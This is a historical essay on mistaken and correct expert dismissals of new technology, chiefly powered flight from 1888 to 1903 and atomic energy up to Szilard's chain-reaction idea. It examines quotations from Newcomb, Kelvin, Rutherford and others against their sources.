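# Expert dismissals shortly before technological breakthroughs

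## What counts as a mistaken dismissal

On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford warned a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of drawing power from the transmutation of atoms were "the merest moonshine", as the journal Nature reported in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933). The next day, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, the physicist Leo Szilard read about the talk in The Times and thought of the neutron chain reaction, which was first achieved on 2 December 1942.

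A dismissal, such as Rutherford's remark, is a public or recorded judgement by a qualified person that a capability is impossible, far off or not worth pursuing. It is mistaken if the capability then arrives much sooner than the speaker said or implied, and correct if the capability fails to arrive in the stated time or a claimed result proves false. The best-known mistaken dismissals concern powered flight, nuclear energy, computer Go and the prediction of protein structure, and people now cite them when somebody doubts what artificial intelligence will be able to do. How strongly they support that argument depends on details that most retellings omit, starting with what the expert meant.

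### Four things an expert may mean

Some experts mean that a capability is impossible in principle, because a law of nature or a chain of reasoning rules it out. Such a claim fails when a premise is false. Joseph Le Conte, a professor of natural history at the University of California, published a clear example in 1888, which Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* reprints. He argued that no animal much heavier than 50 pounds can fly, that the animal body is a better machine than any that people can hope to build, and that a flying machine with its fuel and engineer must weigh at least three or four hundred pounds. He concluded that a true flying machine is physically impossible. The conclusion follows from the premises, but a machine heavier than that took off in 1903, so at least one premise was false. It was most likely the one about what people can hope to build, a guess about future engines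 that Le Conte counted among three "indisputable facts".

An argument in principle can also rule out only one way of doing something. The astronomer Joseph de Lalande wrote in May 1782 that nobody would ever rise into the air and float there, because this would take wings of tremendous size. Eighteen months later, two Frenchmen went up in a balloon, which needs no wings.

A present-means claim is weaker. The speaker says that known methods cannot do the job but allows that a new one could. For example, Thomas Jefferson wrote in an 1822 letter that finding a way to steer through the air was "against no law of Nature", but that doing it by mechanical means alone would need some principle not yet generally known. If a new method then turns up, the claim is still correct as worded, and anyone who took it to mean "never" misread it. A present-means claim is false only if the known methods were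 enough after all. The astronomer Simon Newcomb made this mistake in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), where he wrote that a craft able to carry even one man about at pleasure would require "the discovery of some new metal or some new force". The Wright brothers built one within the decade without either.

Other experts accept that a breakthrough will come but wrongly predict that it is decades away. Even someone who understands the problem well can misjudge how soon it will be solved. In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright admitted that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903.

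Finally, an expert may think a capability possible but useless. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had advised the Wrights by letter since 1900, read a paper on 30 December 1903, thirteen days after their first powered flights, and Popular Science Monthly (1904) printed it in March. Chanute predicted that flying machines would be fast and that people would use them for sport, but wrote that they were "not to be thought of as commercial carriers". He reasoned that doubling every length in a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. He knew that a wing carries more per square foot at higher speeds, but didn't expect this to help enough for heavy loads. He also thought that flight would always take about one horsepower per hundred pounds, which left no room for the fuel needed for a long journey.

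The geometry was right, but Chanute misjudged how far engines and speeds would improve. Claims of uselessness often fail this way, because they depend on quantities that later work changes. They can also fail because somebody finds a use the expert never considered.

### Who is speaking

It matters who made the judgement, because people at different distances from the work know different things. A pioneer is a person who went on to make the breakthrough, or whose work led directly to it. Wilbur Wright knew as much about gliding as almost anyone alive in 1901, so ignorance of the field doesn't explain his prediction that people would not fly for fifty years. A specialist works on the same problem but doesn't solve it. Chanute could count as either. After spending several days at the Wrights' camp in November 1903, he called their machine the most promising attempt at flight so far.

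Newcomb and Lalande were eminent scientists from another field. Such people know general physics and have a large reputation, but they may not have followed the recent trials. The public tends to remember their dismissals, probably because their names are familiar, and a reader can easily mistake their fame for expertise in the subject.

On 9 October 1903, an unsigned New York Times editorial put the arrival of a working flying machine one million to ten million years away. Orville Wright wrote in his diary the same day, "We started assembly today." An anonymous editorial writer is not a qualified person, though, and the piece is better evidence of what educated readers found sensible than of what experts believed. BJTonline's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* lists the editorial alongside predictions by a physicist, an astronomer and Wilbur Wright, as if all four were the same mistake.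 The astronomer, William Pickering, was writing in 1910 and did not deny that a machine might cross the Atlantic with a passenger or two, but he thought only the very rich would be able to pay for it.

### A capability, a machine or an announcement

It is easy to mistake a judgment about one machine for a judgment about the whole capability. The US War Department had paid for an aeroplane by the physicist Samuel Langley, and it concluded in its final report of 1903 that experts would need years more work, and thousands of dollars, to produce anything of practical use "on these lines". The department was right about Langley's machine, which had failed, and the Wrights flew the same year with a different design. Thomas Edison had made a broader claim in 1895, when he told the New York World that the aeroplane's possibilities "have been exhausted" and that inventors must turn elsewhere. He wrongly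 rejected a whole approach to flight, but still believed flight was possible.

Doubting an announced result is different from making a forecast, because people can check the existing evidence. When Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays at the end of 1895, the British physicist William Thomson, Lord Kelvin, thought it was a hoax. Röntgen sent him the paper, and on 17 January 1896 Kelvin wrote back "very much astonished and delighted". In May he had his own hand X-rayed. Kelvin made a different kind of mistake from Le Conte's, since his doubt lasted only a few weeks and ended when he saw the data.

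### Four outcomes

Experts also expect things, and they are sometimes right in what they dismiss. Crossing the two judgements with the two results gives four outcomes.

| | The capability arrived soon | The capability did not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **Dismissed** | Lalande on people rising into the air, 1782 (balloon ascent, 1783) | Kelvin on a self-acting machine that moves heat from a colder body to a hotter one, 1851 (nobody has built one) |
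| **Expected** | Kelvin on wireless telegraphy across the oceans, 1902 (commercial Atlantic service, 1907) | A. D. Baxter on routine passenger flight at four times the speed of sound, 1966 (due by 2016) |

Kelvin appears in two of the table's four cells, and his views on flight could put him in a third. Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* reproduces his 1851 impossibility claim, which is a form of the second law of thermodynamics. It is as flat a denial as anything Le Conte wrote, and it has held for 175 years. His forecast about wireless comes from a speech in New York, which The Spectator (1902) welcomed as remarkable testimony "from a man who does not dream".

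Famous lists of bad predictions draw almost entirely on the top-left cell, dismissals that proved wrong. BJTonline also includes Baxter, a president of the Royal Aeronautical Society who expected interplanetary travel within fifty years, but people compiling blunders leave out forecasts that came true and dismissals that held. Because of this selection effect, in which cases are listed for being striking, readers cannot use such lists to estimate how often dismissals are wrong.

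Even classifying a forecast takes some care. In 1901, Wilbur Wright said that people would not fly for fifty years, which meant not before 1951. The same year, the novelist H. G. Wells wrote that a successful aeroplane would fly long before 2000 "and very probably before 1950". They named nearly the same date, but Wells is remembered as farsighted and Wright as mistaken, because Wells gave mid-century as the latest likely date and Wright gave it as the earliest.

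### Checking the quotation

A case can count only after a check of the exact words, the date, the source, what people knew at the time, and how long the capability then took to arrive. The wording alone can change a remark's meaning. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that, according to Rutherford, experiments had already proved the hopes of atomic power to be moonshine. In another version, Rutherford spoke only of "the means at present at our disposal", which is a much safer claim because it covers only the methods available at the time.

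Kelvin's best-known remark on flight is "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible". BJTonline, Futility Closet's *Three Strikes* (2007) and even MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' website on the history of mathematics, attribute it to him and date it to 1895, but none of them gives a source. Today in Science History calls it a misquotation with "no known authentic source in these words".

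Kelvin certainly did write a letter to Baden-Powell on 8 December 1896. Pritchard's *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow* printed the full text with a facsimile of the handwriting. Baden-Powell, an army officer, had just become honorary secretary of the Aeronautical Society, which was close to collapse. Six of its eleven council members had resigned, and it had five guineas left. He was writing to leading scientists to ask them to join. Kelvin declined, replying that he had been greatly interested in Baden-Powell's work with kites but had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning", and expected no good results "from any of the trials we hear of".

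The letter is a dismissal, but it differs from the famous line in that Kelvin offered no argument and did not use the word "impossible". He was privately expressing a lack of confidence while declining a membership. He was also judging both the capability and the machines then on trial. He was arguably right about the machines, since none of the powered ones ever carried a pilot through a controlled flight.

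Baden-Powell had first lifted a man with a kite, which is heavier than air, in January 1894, and had gone up more than 100 feet himself in 1895. If Kelvin had followed that work with interest, he can hardly have believed that only a balloon could hold a person up. He seems to have doubted that a heavier-than-air craft could carry a person from place to place.

The letter came seven years before the Wrights' first powered flights, not eight as the lists imply. Other entries are much further out. Futility Closet has Kelvin calling X-rays a hoax in 1883, twelve years before Röntgen announced them, but his disbelief followed the announcement and lasted only a few weeks. It also has him declaring in 1897 that radio had no future. If he ever said so, he had plainly changed his mind by the time of the New York speech. There is no evidence for its claim that he announced in 1900 that physics had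 nothing new left to discover. In April of that year, he gave a lecture about two "clouds" over physics, meaning two problems that existing theory could not resolve. Textbooks misreport that lecture too, and *Kelvin clouds* traces mistakes about where he gave it and what the second cloud was to writers who had not looked up the original.

Kelvin was still wrong about flight. In a newspaper interview in 1902, less than two years before the Wrights flew, he predicted that "No balloon and no aeroplane will ever be practically successful". The word "ever" makes this a stronger statement than anything in the letter, and he no longer made an exception for balloons. Because he was predicting practical success, the last of the five checks, the time to arrival, has no single answer. He was refuted within two years if the flights of 17 December 1903 count, the longest of which lasted 59 seconds, but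 it took another decade or so if the aeroplane had to be useful enough to justify its cost.

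## Powered flight, 1894 to 1903

Kelvin never explained why he doubted the aeroplane, but several prominent Americans gave their reasons. The most notable was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who published his case twice in the 27 months before the Wrights flew.

### Birds and past failures

Le Conte argued in 1888 that natural selection had spent ages perfecting the bird and had still produced no flying bird heavier than about fifty pounds. He added that a flying machine would also have to lift a human engineer weighing 150 pounds, whereas the brain that steers a bird weighs about an ounce. A Utah newspaper ran the argument as *A Flying Machine*, bringing it to people who never saw the magazine that first printed it.

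The weak point of the argument against powered flight was its comparison of muscles with engines. In 1894 Octave Chanute estimated that birds produce one horsepower per twenty pounds or so of muscle in ordinary flight, and one per five or six pounds in the short burst of take-off. By then Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, had built a steam engine that weighed eight pounds per horsepower and could sustain that power.

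The Wrights drew the opposite conclusion from the same animals. Wilbur said in a 1909 deposition, reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, that people had made human flight "the standard of impossibility". The brothers came to believe that people could fly because so many creatures with very different bodies already did.

Rear Admiral George Melville, engineer-in-chief of the US Navy, based his argument on past progress. In a 1901 passage reprinted by Futility Closet, he wrote that as far as a commercial solution was concerned, man was "no nearer fulfillment" than when he first dreamed of flying. The word "commercial" may make this claim a little easier to defend, but it was still a poor description of the previous ten years. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides between 1891 and his death in 1896, some of them over 1,000 feet long, according to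 *The Achievement of Flight*, a chapter of a NASA history of aerodynamics.

Still, repeated failures had made the field look hopeless. The Wrights recalled in *The Early History of the Airplane* that hopes had run high from 1885 and then collapsed. Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, a machine that Clément Ader built with French government money failed, and Lilienthal and the British glider pilot Percy Pilcher died in crashes.

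### Newcomb's scaling argument

In *Is the Airship Coming?*, Newcomb argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine gives it eight times the weight but only four times the wing area, the same geometry that Chanute later applied to commercial carriers. He estimated that a bigger engine would have less than eight times the power, so it wouldn't close the gap. Thinner parts would save weight but lose strength. He concluded that the first machine to fly would be the smallest possible one, built by a watchmaker and carrying nothing heavier than an insect.

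Newcomb repeated the argument in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. This time he imagined a flying machine that fits in a watch-case and can carry one button around a room. If the inventor doubles every dimension, he wrote, the new machine may carry two or three buttons but no more than four. A newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, repeated the example and called Newcomb's outlook "very gloomy".

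Newcomb asked how many enlargements it would take before the machine could no longer lift itself, but didn't work out the answer. His premises supply one. Suppose the empty machine weighs a quarter as much as a button, and measure every weight in buttons:

| Size | Weight of the empty machine | Load at the original speed | Speed needed for the load to grow with the machine | Load at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
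| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.41 | 8 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 4.5 | 1.73 | 27 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 64 |
| 5 | 31.25 | 0 | 2.24 | 125 |

A machine enlarged to five times its original size can barely lift itself at the original speed. A machine that size is still a toy, and Newcomb doubted that one of any size could carry a person.

Newcomb also objected that an aeroplane stays up only while it moves, so its owner, travelling at several hundred feet per second, would have no safe way to slow down. "Once he stops he falls a dead mass", he wrote in the passage that Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) quotes. He argued that tilting the wings more steeply would only add resistance. In 1901 he had written that a steamship with a broken engine floats until help arrives, but a flying machine would drop "like a wounded bird". Like Le Conte, he also worried about the pilot's weight. Those 150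 pounds of dead weight "may well prove an insurmountable obstacle", he wrote in the 1903 article that Beaty copied out in *Re: Newcomb's paper* (1999).

Newcomb's remaining argument drew on the history of invention. Optimists argued that science had already produced many wonders, so it would produce flight too. Newcomb answered that most of those wonders had come in areas where nobody was looking for them. He thought an imaginative person in 1800 would have predicted flying machines but not the telegraph. Mathematicians, on the other hand, had spent thousands of years trying to construct a square equal in area to a given circle, then proved it impossible by the classical methods. Newcomb put flight among the old problems of this kind.

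He did leave room for a discovery. In the 1903 article, quoted by Today in Science History, he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than a bird. When he reworked the essay for his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he weakened this to "not impossible". The book also contains his most famous sentence, that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces can take people far through the air, and that this is as firmly proved as "any physical fact" could be. The Wrights had made their first powered flights more than two years earlier. After his death, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) quoted the sentence against him when a young pilot had flown between those cities.

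### Where the argument fails

The geometry is correct, and it describes a real difficulty. As boys, the Wrights built larger copies of a flying toy and found that a much larger one "failed to work so well", as they recalled in an account printed in American Heritage.

Newcomb mistakenly held the speed fixed. A wing's lift grows with its area and with the square of its speed through the air. Physicists had known since the seventeenth century that the force of moving air follows this rule. If a machine of twice the size flies 1.41 times as fast, each square foot of wing lifts twice as much. That is exactly enough to support the extra weight, so the load can grow as fast as the machine does.

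He had everything he needed to reach this answer. In the same essay, he explained that a plane at a slight angle can bear any weight if it moves fast enough, and that one ten feet square could hold up a man at a few hundred feet per second. But he treated speed as a preliminary matter and never included it in the scaling law, which he considered more fundamental.

A larger machine must fly faster, which takes more power. The power needed to fly is the air resistance multiplied by the speed, so a machine of twice the size needs about 1.41 times as much power for each pound it weighs. The weight of an engine per horsepower therefore limits the size of a workable machine, and a lighter engine raises that limit. In 1890 the lightest engines Chanute could find weighed 60 pounds per horsepower for steam and 88 for gas. In September 1901, introducing Wilbur Wright's lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments*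 to the Western Society of Engineers, he put steam engines at 10 pounds and gas engines at 12½ to 15. That same month, McClure's printed Newcomb's claim that a machine able to carry a man would require a new metal or a new force. The lighter engines also weaken Newcomb's argument from history, since centuries of failure with heavy engines, or none, are poor evidence about an attempt with a light one.

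A wing can get its stiffness from a frame instead of a solid sheet. In 1901 Newcomb wanted a metal sheet twenty metres square and one millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and no heavier than a ton, which would have had more than eight times the wing area of the Wrights' machine. The brothers instead stretched cloth over wooden ribs and braced two wings, one above the other, with struts and wires. Alexander Graham Bell had already pointed out that an inventor can change a machine's design while enlarging it, in effect by joining many small machines. Newcomb agreed and said that his law covered only machines built on the same model, so it did not rule out a large machine of a new design.

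The Wrights' 1903 Flyer weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot and had about 510 square feet of wing, so each square foot had to support roughly 1.5 pounds. Its average airspeed was 31 miles per hour, or 45 feet per second. The pressure of air moving at that speed (half its density times the speed squared) is about 2.5 pounds per square foot. The wings had to produce lift per square foot equal to 60 percent of this, which a gently curved wing can do.

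The Flyer's engine gave about 12 horsepower. If the propellers converted three quarters of that into useful work, they could produce about 110 pounds of thrust, enough to keep the Flyer up as long as its air resistance was below a seventh of its weight. The engine weighed about 180 pounds, or 15 pounds per horsepower, which was no better than the gas engines Chanute had described two years before.

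Newcomb was partly right about slowing down. A wing that moves too slowly does lose its lift, and Lilienthal was killed after a gust tipped his glider's nose up and it stalled. But if an aeroplane's engine stops, the pilot can lower the nose and glide, with gravity keeping the machine moving, as Lilienthal had always done in his engineless craft. To land, the pilot slows down close to the ground while tilting the wings to maintain lift. The added resistance that worried Newcomb then acts as a useful brake. His figure of several hundred feet per second was also far too high for a machine with large wings. Flying into a 21-mile-per-hour wind, the Flyer crossed the ground at about 10 miles per hour.

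Newcomb applied the scaling law more successfully to airships. A balloon's lift grows with its volume, but its air resistance grows only with its surface area, so a larger balloon is better. He recommended a rigid one at least 800 feet long. German airships of about that length carried passengers across the Atlantic in the 1920s and 1930s.

### Chanute's calculation

Chanute knew the same law. In 1894 he completed a survey of earlier attempts at flight, in which he therefore advised inventors to build the smallest machine that could carry one person, and then asked how heavy its engine could be.

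From experiments by Maxim, Samuel Langley and others, he estimated that a machine with fixed wings could hold up about 100 pounds per horsepower. He thought half of this could be engine and fuel, which allowed 50 pounds per horsepower. The best steam engines then weighed about 10. Flapping wings allowed 25 pounds, and lifting screws, like a helicopter's, only 15. His estimate of the lift was too high, since the Flyer managed about 62 pounds per horsepower, but engines were far enough below his weight limit that the error did not matter.

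Chanute also broke flight down into ten problems, including lift, engine, propulsion, materials, balance, steering, take-off and landing, and assessed the progress on each. He thought all of them could be overcome. Balance worried him most, because almost every practical failure had come from losing it. He recommended learning to control a full-sized glider in the wind before adding an engine, and thought success might not be far off. He also answered Newcomb's objection nine years before Newcomb raised it. He expected landing speeds of 20 to 40 miles per hour and noted that a pilot might stop as a bird does, by tilting back and spreading the wings.

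Fijnje, a retired Dutch engineer who had held the highest post in his country's public service, expected an early solution too. He reviewed the field in a book that appeared in English in 1894. The hopeful engineers had studied the experiments in detail. Newcomb cited Maxim's trials, but mostly to note that Maxim had never followed them up.

### Langley's failures and the New York Times

Langley, Secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had already succeeded with models. In 1896 a steam-powered one, weighing thirty pounds with wings about thirteen feet across, flew more than half a mile over the Potomac. His full-sized machine, the Aerodrome, had a petrol engine of about 52 horsepower, more than four times as powerful as the Flyer's. His assistant Charles Manly had developed the engine and was to be the pilot.

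On 7 October 1903 the Aerodrome slid along 70 feet of track on top of a houseboat, left the end at about 40 feet per second and plunged into the river. Manly climbed out unhurt. Langley, who was not there, told a reporter that the accident was "due wholly to the launching ways", meaning that a clutch had failed to release the machine cleanly. Scientific American's *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome* (1903) accepted that such experiments often go wrong and treated this one as a step towards a solution. Langley tried again on 8 December, but the Aerodrome broke up as it left the track, and Manly struggled out from under the wreck in icy water.

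The New York Times published its editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* (1903) two days after the October trial. It was right about Langley's machine, as the December crash confirmed, but it explained the failure poorly. The writer assumed that learned men like Langley had worked out their equations with "infallible exactness", and blamed the gap between exact calculations and imprecise workmanship. In fact, the calculations were a large part of the problem. *The Achievement of Flight* faults Langley for assuming that results from scale models would carry over directly to a full-sized machine. Newcomb thought the scaling law ruled out a machine that could carry a person, whereas Langley took too little account of it when he built one. According to a reader's comment on Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong*, Glenn Curtiss got the Aerodrome into the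 air years later, but only after redesigning it, and even then it barely flew.

The editorial has almost no value as a forecast about flight in general. The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. He argued that birds help their own development by trying to fly, while a machine is passive matter, so he multiplied both figures by a thousand to get one million to ten million years. He was plainly joking to some extent, but he seriously thought of design as a slower form of evolution, when it is faster. An engineer can discard a bad wing in an afternoon instead of waiting for an unsuccessful bird to die and the next generation to improve on it. Late in 1901, the Wrights tested up to two hundred wing shapes in about two months.

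### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

They ran those tests because their gliders had disappointed them. The 1900 glider had been promising, and in a letter to Chanute that November, printed by Smithsonian Education, Wilbur wrote about its method of balancing, in which the pilot tilts the wing more steeply at one end than at the other. But the glider had lifted less than expected, so for the summer of 1901 the brothers built a larger one, with wings 22 feet long and 7 feet deep and the stronger curve that Lilienthal had recommended.

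The glider's wings produced about a third of the lift the Wright brothers had calculated, and more resistance than they expected. Flattening the wings' curve helped, and Wilbur glided nearly 390 feet. But when he tried to turn, the machine sometimes swung the opposite way, and one crash threw him through the front elevator. Chanute, who watched some of the trials, told the brothers that nobody had ever done better. When they compared the results with the time and money they had spent, they thought of giving up.

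On the way home in August, Wilbur made his famous prediction that human flight was far off, but his exact words are uncertain. In his speech to the Aéro-Club de France on 5 November 1908, he recalled saying fifty years, and joked that the mistake had made him refrain "from all prediction" ever since, as Great Aviation Quotes records. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives another version, in which he said that men would fly one day but not in the brothers' lifetime. Orville remembered "Not within a thousand years". These are all recollections by men who had since succeeded, and such stories are often embellished over time. For a man of 34, fifty years and a lifetime are about the same, so Wilbur probably did say something of the kind.

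He was pessimistic because his glider's performance didn't match the published figures and he didn't know why. Unlike Newcomb, he had no argument that flight was impossible.

Chanute's invitation to address the Western Society of Engineers arrived within days, and Wilbur's sister Katharine persuaded him to accept. Preparing the lecture made him review everything the brothers had done. On 18 September Wilbur told the engineers that the difficulties lay in the wings, the engine and control in the air, and that two of the three were already partly solved. According to the commission's chronology, *Wilbur and Orville Wright*, he also said that the accepted figures for air pressure seemed to be wrong. By 6 October the brothers were testing small wing surfaces on a bicycle wheel. They then built a wind tunnel, a wooden box about six feet long with a fan at one end and a balance inside to measure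 the forces on miniature wings.

Wind tunnel tests showed the Wrights why their wings had produced less lift than predicted. Engineers calculated lift by multiplying the wing area, the square of the airspeed, a number for the wing's shape and angle, and a constant for air pressure. The usual value of the constant was 0.005, in pounds, square feet and miles per hour, but the Wrights found that it should be about 0.0033. That error alone had inflated every prediction by about half. Much of the remaining shortfall came from applying Lilienthal's figures, which held for his own long wings, to stubby ones.

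The 1902 glider had wings 32 feet long and only 5 feet deep, and it lifted about as much as the brothers had calculated. A vertical tail, which they soon made movable, corrected the false turns. They made about a thousand glides that autumn, the longest more than 600 feet. Wilbur had based his prediction that flight was fifty years away on measurements that didn't fit the theory, and a few months of work had resolved that conflict. The brothers still needed an engine and propellers. Since nobody had a usable theory of propellers, they treated each blade as a small wing moving in a circle and designed it using their wind tunnel data.

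On 17 December 1903, nine days after Langley's second crash, the Wright brothers flew four times from level sand near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Orville went first and covered 120 feet in 12 seconds. Wilbur made the longest flight, covering 852 feet in 59 seconds. A gust then overturned the Flyer and damaged it too badly to fly again. Orville's telegram to their father, which *The Achievement of Flight* reproduces, misstates the longest time as 57 seconds and ends "inform press home Christmas".

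## Atomic energy, 1903 to 1942

In May 1903, the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had been studying radioactivity in Montreal with Ernest Rutherford, called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that perhaps awaited only a suitable detonator. That same year, Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings, which meant its atoms were constantly releasing energy. Rutherford never questioned that atoms held enormous energy, whereas the Wright brothers' doubters questioned whether a flying machine could work at all. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces a forty-year argument over whether anyone could extract the atom's energy.

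### Hopes before 1933

In his 1904 textbook, Rutherford wrote that a small quantity of matter would yield an enormous amount of energy if anyone could control how fast radioactive atoms break up. In 1914 he told the US National Academy of Sciences that every attempt to change that rate had failed. H. G. Wells had just described such control in *The World Set Free*, a novel about atomic bombs, and Rutherford said the prospect did not "at present seem at all promising". Soddy knew about the same failures, but in 1915 he said that nobody knew how to release the energy "yet", and he fully expected that somebody would.

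Francis Aston, who had built an instrument for weighing atoms, gave the optimists better numbers. Four hydrogen atoms weigh 4.032 units and one helium atom weighs 4, so turning hydrogen into helium would convert 0.8 percent of the mass into energy, according to Einstein's E = mc². In 1922 Aston told the British Association that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back at full speed.

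Few of the optimists gave dates. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably master atomic energy, perhaps soon, perhaps in a century. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected it to come after travel to the Moon, but the first reactor ran nearly 27 years before the first Moon landing.

Robert Millikan, the head of Caltech, drew the opposite conclusion from Aston's measurements. The measurements showed that only the heaviest elements would release energy by breaking up, and Millikan pointed out in 1928 that these elements make up less than one percent of all matter. As Badash and colleagues note, he ignored the energy available from joining light atoms, and one percent of the earth's crust is still a large amount of ore.

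### The moonshine remark

Hopes rose again in 1932 after two discoveries at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, which Rutherford directed. James Chadwick identified the neutron, a particle about as heavy as a proton but with no electric charge. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton built a machine that fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei, the dense cores of its atoms, into pairs of helium nuclei. One newspaper promised "the complete abolition of irksome manual labour". Rutherford disliked such stories and attacked them at the British Association meeting in September 1933.

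The Times and the New York Times reported the speech the next day, and Nature did so later that week. A. S. Eve's biography of Rutherford, which came out in 1939, has yet another wording. The versions differ in what Rutherford ruled out and for how long:

| Version | What he ruled out | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The Times | Finding a source of power in "the transformation of the atoms" | Not stated |
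| New York Times | Using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge | The present |
| Nature | Finding sources of power in atomic transmutations | Not stated |
| Eve's biography | Controlling atomic energy well enough for commercial use | "not likely ever" |

*Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (2024) reprints the Times report, which gives the most context. Rutherford granted that a reaction might yield much more energy than the proton supplied, but said that "on the average" nobody could expect to gain energy this way. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cabled summary in New Zealand, gave the conclusion without that reasoning.

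Only Eve's version predicts the distant future. *Lord Rutherford of Nelson, His 1908 Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (2008) also dates it to a talk in 1933. Rutherford could have said all of these things, since a person can think that present methods are hopeless and also doubt that better ones will come. But the New York Times wording was correct about the methods available at the time, whereas the forecast in Eve's biography was wrong.

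Rutherford supplied the figures behind his view in a lecture in January 1936. A proton that split a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electron volts (MeV), where one MeV is the energy a proton gains from a million volts. Only about one proton in 100 million managed it. For protons of 1 MeV each, the sum is:

- Energy spent per successful reaction: 100,000,000 × 1 MeV = 100,000,000 MeV
- Energy released per successful reaction: 17 MeV
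- Shortfall: 100,000,000 ÷ 17 ≈ 6,000,000

The experimenters therefore used about six million times as much energy as they released, even if the accelerator wasted none. Counting only the successful proton gave a seventeenfold energy gain, which helps to explain the headlines.

One proton in 17 would have had to succeed for the method to break even. Raising the voltage increased the success rate, but each miss then wasted more energy. At 10 MeV, ten protons in every 17 would have had to succeed. Most failed because they lost their energy to the electrons in the target and the positively charged nuclei repelled them. Einstein compared the method to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds. A physics blog post, *Advent calendar #23* (2011), likens it to making antimatter in an accelerator and burning it as fuel. Rutherford was right about accelerators, and no later improvement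 has turned Cockcroft and Walton's method into a practical source of power.

### What other scientists expected

The day after the speech, an Associated Press story quoted several American scientists. The physicist I. I. Rabi and the chemists Victor La Mer and Samuel Lind agreed with Rutherford. H. H. Sheldon, who chaired the physics department at New York University, would not believe that scientists had finished discovering new fundamental principles. Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, was unsure of success but called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship".

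Lawrence hoped to improve the accelerator by a factor of millions. Sheldon hoped for something new and turned out to be right, but people can hope for that with any unsolved problem, and his hope gave nobody an idea of where to look.

In 1934, the Soviet theorist Lev Landau was asked whether nuclear energy was science fiction. He replied that it seemed so for charged particles, but that a reaction which neutrons start and which releases more neutrons would solve the problem. The physicist Rudolf Peierls told this story at a symposium more than forty years later, so hindsight may have made the wording more precise. When Einstein visited Pittsburgh in December 1934, a local paper ran the headline "Atom Energy Hope is Spiked by Einstein".

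Scientists still disagreed about whether atomic energy could be put to practical use. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had discovered artificial radioactivity with his wife Irène, predicted in his 1935 Nobel lecture that scientists would learn to produce explosive chain reactions. The astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote that year that practical atomic energy could not be "more than a dream for idle moments", although in 1920 he had publicly wondered whether people would one day release it. In January 1936 Niels Bohr, perhaps the most respected nuclear theorist alive, said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become".

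Bohr thought that a much more violent impact might make a whole nucleus explode, though he didn't expect this to provide usable energy. But a slow neutron can split uranium, and Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had unknowingly been doing this since 1934. In January 1939, the month news of fission reached the United States, H. C. Dickinson of the National Bureau of Standards classed atomic energy as "possible, but unattainable practically" in a government report. Reporters and historians happened to preserve these opinions, so they show the range of views but not how common each was.

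### Whether Rutherford meant it

The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford played down atomic energy on purpose. *Advent calendar #23* quotes Jenkin suggesting that Rutherford followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a new weapon and a dreadful war.

Some evidence suggests that Rutherford thought atomic energy might be usable. In 1916 he said publicly that he hoped nobody would release the energy until people had learned to live in peace, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes him as fearing its release. Around 1930, at a Royal Society party, he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. Hankey later confirmed the story. In the January 1936 lecture, Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if somebody could produce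 them cheaply. MacGregor (2011), in *Ernest Rutherford*, reports that the physicist Jim Al-Khalili also thinks Rutherford knew that people might extract energy from atoms.

All this is good evidence that Rutherford thought atomic energy might be possible, but not that he hid this belief. The 1936 lecture even counts against Jenkin's claim that he did, because Rutherford named the most promising route, neutrons, in front of an audience, and Nature printed what he said.

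Rutherford was also dismissive in private. In January 1922 he told his friend Arthur Smithells not to worry about atomic disintegration, because anything of the kind "should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". He may only have been soothing a friend, and he was writing ten years before the neutron was discovered, but he seems to have meant it. Badash and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the 1933 remark, that wild speculation irritated him.

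The argument in the letter is weak, though the physicist Otto Frisch used a version of it again in 1939, when he took the existence of uranium deposits as a sign that a chain reaction could not happen. The deposits show only that ore doesn't normally react by itself. People can purify uranium and arrange it in ways that nature almost never does. (One deposit, in Gabon, did run as a natural reactor about two billion years ago.)

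### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard fled Germany in spring 1933 and had never worked on nuclei. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he was crossing Southampton Row in London, thinking about Rutherford's speech, when it occurred to him that some element might absorb one neutron and emit two.

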